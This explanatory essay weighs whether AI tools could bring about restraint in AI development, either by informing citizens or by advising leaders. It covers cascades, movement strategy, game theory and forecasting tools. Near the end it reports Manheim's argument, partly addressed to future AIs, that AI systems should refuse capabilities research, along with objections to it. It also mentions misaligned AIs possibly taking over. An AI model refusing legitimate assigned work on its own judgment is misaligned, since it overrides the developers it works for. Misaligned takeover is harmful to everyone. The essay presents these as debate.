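# Informing the Public or Advising Leaders: Two Ways AI Tools Might Lead to Restraint in AI Development

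## Two routes from AI advice to restraint

Restraint in AI development means deliberately developing or releasing advanced AI more slowly than would otherwise happen. Some researchers hope that AI systems could help people choose restraint by reasoning well and honestly about where AI development leads. They picture two routes. On the public route, AI tools help citizens understand AI risk, and citizens press governments and companies for restraint. On the advisory route, heads of government, officials or company leaders receive AI-produced analysis directly and choose restraint. Majorities in opinion polls already favor caution, yet policy has moved little, so it matters which step between public concern and policy change is failing.

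### What restraint covers, and why it might have to come early

One small form of restraint is for a company to hold back a single model. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes how companies can plan such delays in advance through if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company delays development or release until protective measures Y are in place. Unless it is willing to fall behind, a company can slow down alone only while its lead over its rivals lasts.

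A national rule binds every company in a country. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to bar a company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares this to the detailed safety cases that regulators already require in nuclear power and commercial aviation.

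The largest form of restraint would be an international pause. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described what a credible pause would require. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to pause, so Fortune (2026) overstated their position when it reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause.

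Restraint can also be informal. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) counts protests, boycotts, withdrawals of investment and public wariness of AI products as forms of restraint. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) includes moving people and money from riskier to safer research.

The argument for acting early rests on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability as AI systems design their own successors. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes it as a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that makes AI more capable, so each advance improves the labor available for the next. Some of that loop already exists. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that quarter the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in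 2024. Favaro and Clark caution that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People at the company also still chose which problems were worth working on.

Safety research takes time, and a feedback loop like this could leave too little of it. Carlsmith describes each developer as having a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build safely). The danger begins when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. This could happen quickly if AI labor speeds up capability research much more than safety research, and the developer would then have to deliberately hold the frontier back.

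Institutions would have less time too. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), written for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi considers the suggestion that advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. At that rate, a legislature would have six months to make a decision that would once have taken five years. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats the arrival of AI agents with strong research and engineering skills as a natural deadline for having safety and governance measures ready, because after that governments may recognize new threats too late.

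Delay also does harm if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could prevent most deaths from disease and make other catastrophes less likely, because people it might have saved would die during the wait. Carlsmith's rough calculation starts from the roughly 0.75% of the world's people who die each year and an estimated yearly risk of about 0.1% of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Suppose superintelligence would remove both risks entirely. Another year of delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points, counting only the survival of civilization, or by about 1 percentage point, counting the lives of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people now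 alive, concluded in 2026 that a few years was about the longest worthwhile delay.

### Goldhaber's argument for AI advisers

Whether the danger is real, and how much delay it justifies, are hard questions, and AI systems might help answer them. Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, turns that hope into an argument with three premises:

1. People have AI systems that they trust and turn to as advisers.
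2. The trust is well placed, because the advisers have good epistemics. By this Goldhaber means, roughly, that they consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves.
3. The advisers have shared epistemics, a common foundation that allows different advisers and different people to trust one another's reasoning.

Goldhaber concludes that if all three hold, the advisers would tell people to avoid an intelligence explosion if and only if it is dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around that advice.

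The premise about trust is further from present facts than it may seem. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a Google paper, describes millions of people turning to AI systems as guides to the world and cites research in which such systems affected political beliefs. But a persuasive adviser that was wrong could affect beliefs just as much. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects that anyone willing to use enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong truth-finding tools quickly. The hard part will then be making sure that people trust the right tools, and that the tools are accurate on questions whose answers are hard to check.

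Strategic questions about AI are of this kind, so the premise about good reasoning is difficult to verify. Goldhaber admits this and adds that the companies building the advisers have a strong incentive to subtly discourage worries about catastrophe. The "if and only if" is also stronger than good reasoning alone can support. Reliable methods applied to thin evidence give an uncertain answer, such as a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Whether that chance is reason enough to stop depends on what a person values and how they weigh the downsides of waiting, so two honest advisers could agree on the odds and still give different advice.

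Shared methods matter because restraint usually involves more than one party. If AI advisers to two rival governments both recommend slowing down, but neither government can follow how the other's adviser reached that conclusion, each may suspect a trick, and the advisers' agreement is of little use. Goldhaber considers whether good reasoning would automatically produce shared reasoning. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann suggests it might. It shows that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who have common knowledge of each other's conclusions, can't go on disagreeing. Real advisers and real people aren't perfectly rational, so Goldhaber treats shared reasoning as a separate premise. The obvious threat to it is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophantic advisers would entrench each person's existing beliefs.

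Goldhaber then sketches two futures in which the argument works. In the first, called public preference cascades, everyone in the world has a trustworthy adviser who explains what people stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and people speak up once they realize how many others agree. In the second, called stable game theory, every government listens to AI advisers, and rivals come to understand their situation well enough to find agreements that benefit them all.

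Both futures depend on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, or as Goldhaber puts it, "we all know that we all know". For example, if a manager emails ten employees separately to tell them that the firm is moving, all ten know, but each may wonder who else has heard. If the manager announces it at a meeting, they all see that the others have heard and can start arranging to share cars. Both futures also rest on optimistic assumptions about how far good advice spreads, and neither includes a government that receives excellent advice and ignores it.

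Goldhaber warns against building AI advisers to argue for a particular policy. If a developer decides the system's conclusion in advance, people lose their reason to trust it, and without that trust they lose the chance to coordinate. This applies to campaigners for a pause as much as to companies that want to play down the danger. Goldhaber concedes that honest analysis might not support restraint if the danger turned out to be small or the harm from delay large.

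Favaro and Clark raise a related possibility, that AI systems in charge of building their successors might be wise enough to stop the work themselves. In Goldhaber's version, people still make the decision, so the advice has to reach and persuade them.

### Tools that could carry the advice

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) divides the helpful applications of AI into three clusters. Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and what they could do about it. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers, and systems that evaluate how truthful other AI systems are. Coordination-enabling tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. For example, an automated negotiator could search for a deal that all sides prefer without revealing any side's secrets, and an AI arms inspector could check compliance without leaking what it observed. Risk-targeted tools address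 specific dangers directly, for example by automating research into AI safety or by screening for pandemic pathogens.

Goldhaber's advisers are mostly epistemic tools, though in the government scenario they also do some of the negotiator's work. Risk-targeted tools affect restraint less directly. Better information security, for instance, makes it harder to steal a powerful model, and a country that doesn't fear theft has less reason to race. Automated safety research makes a year of delay more useful because more safety work gets done in that time.

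Part of the appeal of all these tools is practical. Forethought points out that a small group can speed up a useful application by itself, by collecting data for it or making it easier to use, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require consensus. A modest head start could matter if it puts a protective capability in place before the danger it protects against. Qureshi gives the example of verification tools arriving a few months earlier, in time for labs or governments to agree on safety commitments before anyone builds a dangerous system. She also doubts that the market will supply everything needed, since traders will pay for financial forecasts but there is much less money in forecasting other things or in reasoning about ethics.

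The same tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, a risk that Forethought and Qureshi both acknowledge. Qureshi proposes distributing the tools widely and equipping key institutions to use them. Powerful people will by default have better tools than everyone else, so an effort aimed only at leaders could widen the gap.

### The two chains

In 2022, Grace described early versions of both routes, neither involving AI tools. Grace suggested that if advanced AI is so dangerous that no well-informed person would want to build it, spreading good information might be most of the coordination needed. Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would bring a decent slowdown, but admitted having little evidence for this. Carlsmith's list of ways AI could support restraint includes AI advice that helps decision-makers choose more wisely by their own standards,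 and AI help in communicating the risks to the public.

The public route begins when an AI tool helps a person understand AI risk better. That understanding has to raise the issue's salience, which is how much weight people give it when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they favor. For example, fares have low salience for a voter who wants cheaper train tickets but chooses a mayor entirely on housing. Grace suspected the same was true of AI risk, since most people might not need convincing that there was a problem but didn't seem to think it the most pressing one. People must then put pressure on policymakers through votes, donations, protests or calls to a legislator's office. Finally, the pressure has to change policy, which depends on responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes when public opinion does. A town council is responsive, for instance, if it moves the recycling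 day after residents turn against the old one.

The advisory route requires only a few people to change their minds, but the analysis must first reach them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* notes that decision-makers often know less than they could because learning takes effort and attention is scarce. A leader who reads the analysis must believe it, even when it is unwelcome, and choose restraint despite rivals, investors or party colleagues. Other people must then carry out the decision. An international pause could fail at this last step even if the leaders are sincere. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Favaro and Clark observe, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

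Each link calls for its own kind of evidence:

| Route | Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Tool to understanding | Experiments on what people believe after using AI tools, and tests for sycophancy and bias |
| Public | Understanding to salience | Polls that ask people to rank AI against other issues |
| Public | Salience to pressure | Voting, campaign spending and organizing around AI in 2025 and 2026 |
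| Public | Pressure to policy | Research on how far policy follows opinion, and the fate of proposed AI limits in the United States |
| Advisory | Tool to access | Leaders' and officials' actual use of AI-produced analysis |
| Advisory | Access to belief | Studies of how officials and experts respond to advice and forecasts |
| Advisory | Belief to decision | Cases in which leaders received warnings of a grave danger |
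| Advisory | Decision to execution | The record of companies and governments in keeping to limits they had accepted |

The public route works only if all four of its links hold. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding and they failed independently, the whole route would work about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A tool that always produced understanding would raise that only to 34%. Carlsmith is similarly unsure how much AI labor in general would help on its own if governments could already institute a pause and mainly lacked political will. Trying both routes doesn't give two independent chances of success, because both begin with the same tools. A developer that trained its model to play down catastrophic risk would mislead both voters and ministers.

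## The case for informing the public

Goldhaber describes a preference cascade in which people learn, without having to ask, how many others share their worry about AI. Each person's adviser would work out that almost everyone else has an equally good adviser and will probably reach the same conclusion. Goldhaber expects a supermajority of people from very different backgrounds to come together this way, and their agreement to halt the race.

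The step from agreeing to acting needs the most explaining, because groups often fail to do things that most of their members want.

### Why a worried crowd can stay quiet

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose 100 people are in a square where a riot might start, and their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 will riot alone and breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

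If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. This small change to the crowd reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then the share at the next step is r(t+1) = F(r(t)). The process stops once F(r) = r. In the second crowd, it stops at 1% because only 1% of the people have a threshold of 1% or lower.

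Granovetter thought such models were especially useful when people clearly prefer an action but don't take it. Public concern about AI may be such a case. Suppose the 100 people are a legislator's constituents, each deciding whether to phone the office about AI. They might be worried and still not call, and a poll in which 70 of them wanted caution wouldn't show how many would call. An adviser that made one person slightly more willing to call could lead everyone else to call if that person filled the gap, but otherwise it might change almost nothing.

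Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people in the model sometimes act before their threshold was met, or hold back after it was. With an average error rate of about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because when a cascade was about to stall, somebody usually acted early by chance and kept it going. Chance could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

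Common knowledge could also get the stuck crowd to act. If all 100 people acted at once, each would see 99 others acting. That would satisfy even the person with threshold 99, so nobody would have a reason to drop out. The crowd can't reach that point one person at a time, but if advisers made everyone confident that everyone else was about to act, all 100 could act together.

However, Granovetter's thresholds are based on how many people act, which Goldhaber's advisers don't show when they reveal what people think. A constituent who will call only if 50 others do may learn that 90 are worried and still not know whether 50 will call. A simple tool could address this by collecting conditional promises ("I'll call if 50 others do") and telling everyone to go ahead once enough people had signed.

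### Whether a cascade would be stronger than a poll

Goldhaber expects the shared knowledge to be "stronger than a poll or petition". Pollsters already report majorities in favor of caution, so the advisers would have to add something polls lack.

AI tools could also make people more aware of what the majority thinks. Pollsters have published surveys on climate change for decades, yet many people still misjudge what others think about it. Gallup reported in June 2026 that 49% of people in high-income countries considered climate change a very serious threat, but only 20% thought that others rated it as seriously. If opinion about AI is similar, many worried people may believe they are unusual, and an AI adviser could correct them. Talking the question through might also make their opinions firmer than ticking a box in a survey would.

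How early speakers voice a concern may also matter. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who leads the research institute MIRI, argues that if speakers seem ashamed of worrying about AI, listeners treat the worry as shameful. People who knew that the worry was common might find it easier to raise plainly.

The best-known examples of cascades come from places where people knew very little about what others thought. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes how Timur Kuran and Susanne Lohmann explained the sudden 1989 uprisings in Eastern Europe. Under authoritarian rule, people couldn't easily tell how many others were discontented, so each protest revealed a great deal. In a democracy with a free press and regular polls, an AI adviser has less to reveal.

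Learning that many others will act can make a person less likely to act. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this with more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong before the city's yearly pro-democracy march. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many of their classmates they thought would. The day before, they told a random group how many classmates were planning to go. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of the turnout and were less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates and were more likely to march.

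The students may have felt that a large march didn't need them, or that it was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Cantoni and colleagues think this pattern is most likely in long-running movements where the government protects basic rights, while a one-time uprising against a dictator may follow Granovetter's logic. Campaigning on AI in a democracy looks more like the Hong Kong case, although phoning a legislator is much easier and safer than joining a march there.

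Resignation could also stop people from acting. In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a majority said that AI at the level of human experts should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Many expected advanced AI to arrive anyway. Someone who thinks the outcome is fixed has little reason to act, even after learning that others object too. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article that argues for involving ordinary people, the campaigner John Sherman describes the task as "persuading people that they can make a difference."

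The kind of cascade Goldhaber describes would probably get more people to say what they think than a poll does. There is less reason to expect it to make them act, unless the advisers also gave them grounds to believe that action would work.

### Tools that exist and tools on paper

Nobody has built an adviser that everyone trusts. Forethought's *Design Sketches: Collective Epistemics*, from December 2025, describes five more limited tools to help people work out what to believe:

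| Tool | What it would do | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Attach context to misleading claims anywhere online | In use on X; the web-wide version is a sketch |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag loaded wording and citations that don't support a claim | Early versions of the checking software, but no smooth reading tool |
| Reliability tracking | Show how accurate a public figure's past statements were | Early prototypes |
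| Epistemic virtue evals | Rank AI systems on qualities such as calibration and resistance to sycophancy | A sketch that suggests starting with a single test |
| Provenance tracing | Show the chain of evidence behind a claim | A sketch with no obvious technical obstacle |

Community notes are the furthest along. Users of the social network X write notes that correct a post or add context, and a note appears with the post if many readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. In 2025 bots began to write some of the notes, though people still decide which ones appear. Other major platforms are adopting similar systems as an alternative to top-down fact-checking, according to the research review *Beyond Community Notes* (2025).

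In Forethought's web-wide version, AI systems would write notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful. A note could then appear before a false claim had spread, and readers' ratings would show whether the prediction was right. Forethought guesses this would cost 1 to 10 cents per tweet-length text, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. Notes also create a little common knowledge, since a reader who sees one knows that people with different politics approved of it and that other readers can see it too.

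Rhetoric highlighting would cost much more. The software would break an article into claims, fetch the works it cites and underline misleading sentences. A person might read 30 pages, or about 600 sentences, in an hour. If the software made five calls to an AI model for each sentence, and each call used 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI models process), the total would be 3 million tokens. Forethought estimated that this would cost at least $1, and possibly hundreds of dollars. Checking widely read articles once for everyone would make more sense than checking whatever each person reads.

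Reliability tracking would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each one against the evidence or later events. A reader who saw an AI executive's forecast could check how that executive's earlier forecasts had turned out. This would help more with recurring questions, such as when a product will be ready, than with whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, since nobody has a track record on that question.

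Forethought expects the largest benefit to come from changed incentives, since people have less reason to lie if they know it will make them look bad. That only works if many people see the ratings, and most people won't go looking for them. Forethought therefore suggests building the tools into websites and browsers that people already use, or giving them to journalists and other experts who inform everyone else.

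ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, reported that more than 30,000 people used its tools in 2025 to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's strategy, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that the main obstacle is that most people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI or of what preventing it would take.

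These messages seem to have persuaded few lawmakers directly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers led about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign the group's statement, or at least 1,000 emails for each signature. About half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed in person later supported its campaign. Lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be more sympathetic, and letters from voters may have made some of them willing to listen, but the comparison suggests that talking to lawmakers directly works better.

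An AI system could make writing to a representative even easier by finding the right official and helping a person put a concern into their own words. But a letter is persuasive partly because it took effort to write. If anyone can produce a thoughtful letter in ten seconds, a legislator's staff will have reason to discount all of them.

### Pressure and consent

Some campaigners would want the public involved even without a cascade. In 2023 Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, argued that people worried about AI had relied too much on working inside companies and governments, and that outside pressure would make the insiders' work easier. In Elmore's example from animal welfare, the Humane League campaigns against the meat producer Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute praises Tyson for investing in a startup that makes meat without slaughter. The hostile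 campaign gives Tyson more reason to cooperate with the friendly group. An AI company facing public anger might likewise welcome outside safety testers it would otherwise keep out.

Elmore wants the public to ask for a global pause on AI development until it is safe to continue. The demand is short and hard to misread, and it puts the burden on companies to show their systems are safe before they proceed. Elmore adds that even mild rules can slow an industry. US federal agencies need an estimated 3.4 years on average to finish an environmental assessment. People usually complain about such delays, but they would be useful for slowing AI development.

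Elmore supports the case with past movements, including the campaigns for women's suffrage and against drunk driving, but admits that it is hard to prove what caused a social change. Elmore claims only that advocacy can achieve its aims, whether or not the results prove desirable. Protest can also have effects that the protesters did not want. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay that leans toward persuading experts and policymakers instead, mentions the view that a backlash against the 1968 protests helped elect Richard Nixon.

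Protests against superintelligence have been small so far. One in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, and Sherman both conclude that a movement should start with what already bothers people, such as jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers. In Transformer's example of a family in Ohio, the father is uneasy about AI rules at work, a data center is going up behind the school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older daughter wonders whether to drop out of college. Each of them could want tighter control of AI companies without first worrying about extinction. On this view, job losses to machines are an earlier stage of the same problem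 as loss of control over them.

Sherman also objects that AI companies are reshaping society without anyone's consent. If building superintelligence could kill everyone, then everyone has a claim to be asked. The same principle applies to restraint. A long delay would deprive some patients of a cure, and they have more reason to accept a decision they had a say in than one a few experts made for them.

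Public consent might also make restraint last longer. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) lists results that insiders achieved without a mass movement, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded. A policy with an organized public behind it should be harder to cancel. But the temperance movement, one of Elmore's examples, won a nationwide ban on alcohol in 1920 and lost it in 1933. Public support protects a policy only while people are willing to put up with its drawbacks, and a pause on AI might have to outlast several elections.

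### How a mass movement could backfire

The best-known case against mobilizing the public is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) by Anton Leicht, a policy researcher and fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht accepts that the public mostly supports regulating AI, but worries that an organized attempt to use that support would damage it.

Part of the objection is that movements have trouble changing their demands. People join for a specific demand and tend to see any change to it as a betrayal, but useful AI policy keeps changing because the technology does. A campaign to pause AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. There is no comparable measure for the risk of extinction, so a movement's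 leaders would struggle to show their members that a new demand was better than the old one.

Elmore answers that the public needs to supply only the aim of a law, while legislators and experts work out the wording. Leicht replies that politicians can satisfy a vague demand with a useless measure. Data centers show how this might happen. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 60% of Americans, including about half of Republicans, opposed building them in their own communities. A mayor who blocks one will please these voters, but the company can build it in the next county. A good AI adviser could tell a voter that the local ban had done little for safety and explain which measure would do more. Members of a movement would then have less need for a fixed slogan.

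Leicht also fears that the movement would look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so partly because the opposition seemed genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 letter writers mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters feel. If politicians learned that a few wealthy donors had recruited and trained those 5,000 people, they would no longer treat the letters as a useful sign, and they might begin to doubt spontaneous support as well. An AI adviser could raise the same suspicion. Officials already watch where AI safety money goes, so a tool that persuaded millions of people to worry about AI would invite questions about who had paid for it.

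Experts could lose credibility through association with radicals. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at the research group Social Change Lab, gives a more hopeful example in Transformer. The group Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht agrees that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart, but doubts the public could do so here, because the AI groups often share funders.

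Police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026. He had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht's side of this argument sees the attack as an example of how a respectable cause gets a bad name. Transformer argues instead that angry people are more dangerous when they have no organized outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. One attack isn't enough to show which side is right.

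Both sides worry about partisan division. Elmore imagines Donald Trump calling for a pause and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* points out that officials manage some catastrophic risks, such as asteroid impacts, without popular demand. It adds that lobbying policymakers is probably faster than changing millions of minds, which matters if dangerous AI is close.

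Keeping quiet may no longer be possible, though. By August 2026, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* was describing data center protests across the United States and reporting that AI had become a far more salient issue than it was six months before. The parties hadn't yet divided sharply over it. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump. Only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans said the same about immigration. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US sees the partisan divide over climate change as a warning and wants messages about AI to appeal to both parties while that is still possible.

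Leicht instead proposes narrow groups, each representing people with a particular stake in AI. Encode, a youth organization, has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. Unions could focus on jobs, and artists on copyright. Such groups are harder to capture and harder to dismiss as a front for AI safety donors. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organizes will shape the result. A union that wins retraining money and artists who win royalties may be satisfied with that, leaving nobody to ask for slower development.

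## The case for advising leaders directly

A president or prime minister who became convinced of the danger could sign an order, fund an inspection agency or call a rival government without waiting for a public movement. Advisers can also work privately, without drawing public attention to superintelligence. According to Transformer, the AI safety field long feared that such attention might set off a race to build it.

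### Rivals who understand the game

Goldhaber's government scenario begins with a dangerous standoff in which many governments and companies have advanced AI, and each has a reason to sabotage the others' systems before anyone gains a decisive advantage. Goldhaber calls this mutually assured malfunction, after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction, in which each superpower knew that launching a nuclear attack would lead to its own destruction. Such a standoff is stable only if all sides understand it.

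In the scenario, every government consults AI advisers. Some are tools that help intelligence agencies with their existing work, and others are more secure versions of the advisers the public uses. They tell each leader where everyone stands and what each possible move would lead to. Goldhaber expects this to make mistaken moves, which game theorists call "trembling hands," less dangerous. Without this advice, for example, a government whose data center catches fire might assume sabotage and retaliate.

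Goldhaber claims that shared advice of this quality would turn a contest into cooperation. To see what would have to change, suppose two governments each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. The invented numbers below show how much one government values each outcome. A disaster counts as −5 for both, whichever caused it.

| This government | Its rival | Value if racing is safe | Average value if any race has a 20% chance of disaster |
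|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −1 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0.6 |

If racing is safe, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Explaining the game to them wouldn't help, because each is already making its best choice.

With a 20% chance of disaster, racing against a rival that holds back is worth only 3, so holding back is better. An accurate adviser could therefore change the decisions of leaders who had thought racing was safe. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 62% likely to do the same.

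Each side therefore needs confidence in the other as well as knowledge of the danger. Leaders might gain some of that confidence from knowing that their rivals are hearing the same advice. Goldhaber also expects the advisers to recommend hardware and institutions that would let governments check on one another, which would help even if they didn't trust each other's advisers.

### AI systems that recommend a pause

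Goldhaber's advisers need strategic competence, the ability to judge the large-scale consequences of choices, including the choice to build stronger AI. Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, proposes that people work to improve this ability in AI systems. A sufficiently competent system might realize that AI systems weren't yet good enough at alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend), philosophy or strategy to design their successors safely. It could then persuade people to pause, and help them do it.

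Dai had hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy so that they could guide people through the whole transition to advanced AI, but came to think this might be too hard. Strategy is difficult to train for some of the same reasons. Developers get little feedback from reality on large strategic choices, since nobody can rerun a decade with a different treaty, and people have to judge the answers themselves. But good strategy has a clearer meaning than good philosophy, and developers can build up to it from smaller strategic tasks that are easier to train.

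AI systems could also refuse to do capabilities research. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, which is partly addressed to future AI systems, David Manheim argues that a model that helps to build its successor is arranging its own replacement, and that the companies moving fastest will take the least care. Dai objects that the systems may not be competent enough to decide to refuse, as many human researchers have not been, and that a company would treat refusal as a fault and could probably remove it with standard training. Manheim concedes that a company could keep trying until it had a system that complied.

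Advice leaves the decision to people, so a company has less reason to treat it as a fault, though it might still do so. A commenter on Manheim's essay wonders what would happen if an AI doing safety research told its lab to slow down. The best arguments might be hard for people to follow, the staff would want to continue, and managers might push to train the AI out of objecting. Someone replying to Dai worries that such training could succeed and leave models biased against accurate assessments of the risk. A minister who consulted one of these models would hear that racing was safe and couldn't easily find out why.

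Another reply says many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, and lack only the power to coordinate the world. An AI adviser that agreed with them would add little unless leaders listened to it more than to human experts. Goldhaber, also replying to Dai, expects strategic competence to improve as AI improves generally, but thinks shared and trusted reasoning will take deliberate work on testing, auditing and institutions.

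Dai offers the plan only to people who are fairly confident that AI systems near human level are aligned. If the systems aren't aligned, being better at strategy would help them take over. A recommendation to pause wouldn't prove that a system was aligned, either. A commenter on Manheim's essay recalls a tabletop exercise in which the AI characters were all misaligned and still basically refused to build superintelligence, because they didn't expect to be able to control it. Their advice would have been sound, but people who followed it would have been relying on misaligned systems.

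An honest adviser might also tell a leader to wait before pausing AI development. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman argues that a pause is most valuable once AI is close to automating AI research. Having six months instead of two for safety work could make an enormous difference at that point, and clear evidence of the danger would make a pause easier to agree on. If the most careful companies stop too early, they lose ground to the least careful and have less influence when that point arrives.

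That leaves little time to decide, which favors a route that depends on few people. William MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes agreeing in advance on when to act. Once an expert panel confirmed that AI had passed a set of technical benchmarks, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and hold an international convention. MacAskill wants the threshold to be early enough to avoid catastrophe but late enough that advanced AI can help delegates deliberate.

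### Forecasts and scenarios on demand

Leaders could use more modest tools before then. In February 2026, Forethought sketched three tools for what it calls strategic awareness, a grounded picture of one's situation and options.

The first tool would make forecasting as easy as a web search. Someone might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn this into several precise questions, look up comparable past cases and other evidence, and estimate a probability for each answer. It would then explain the results, including how the precise questions might differ from what the person had in mind.

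Forethought judged that AI forecasters were already comparable to strong human ones. They should keep improving, because most forecasts eventually prove right or wrong and developers can train on the results. But their calibration is inconsistent. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Past cases are also least helpful for predicting unprecedented events, such as an intelligence explosion.

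The second tool would let leaders explore the consequences of a decision. An official might describe a six-month pause by the United States. AI systems would play China, the leading companies and other actors, and another system, as game master, would judge the effect of each move. After hundreds of runs, the software would report the most common outcomes and the points where a small change made a large difference. The official could then do the same for a decision to keep racing.

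These results would be harder to check than forecasts, since nobody can tell whether a scenario about 2030 was informative until 2030. Running the game many times doesn't solve this. If the game master wrongly assumes that China would cheat on any agreement, the same mistake affects every run, and several hundred runs may make the assumption look well established.

Forethought's third tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. If a company announced a safety pledge, a minister could use the tool to see the company's finances and past conduct, along with several possible motives for the pledge and the evidence for each. This might be especially useful to officials who hear mostly from lobbyists. But some of the most important evidence would be private, and the software might present a plausible guess too confidently.

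A reader with experience in scenario planning raised an objection to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a summary of these sketches. The reader argued that the main value of scenario planning often comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future. If software did this thinking for them, leaders could lose the skill and feel less connected to future generations. They might also accept the software's four options when somebody with local knowledge would have thought of a fifth.

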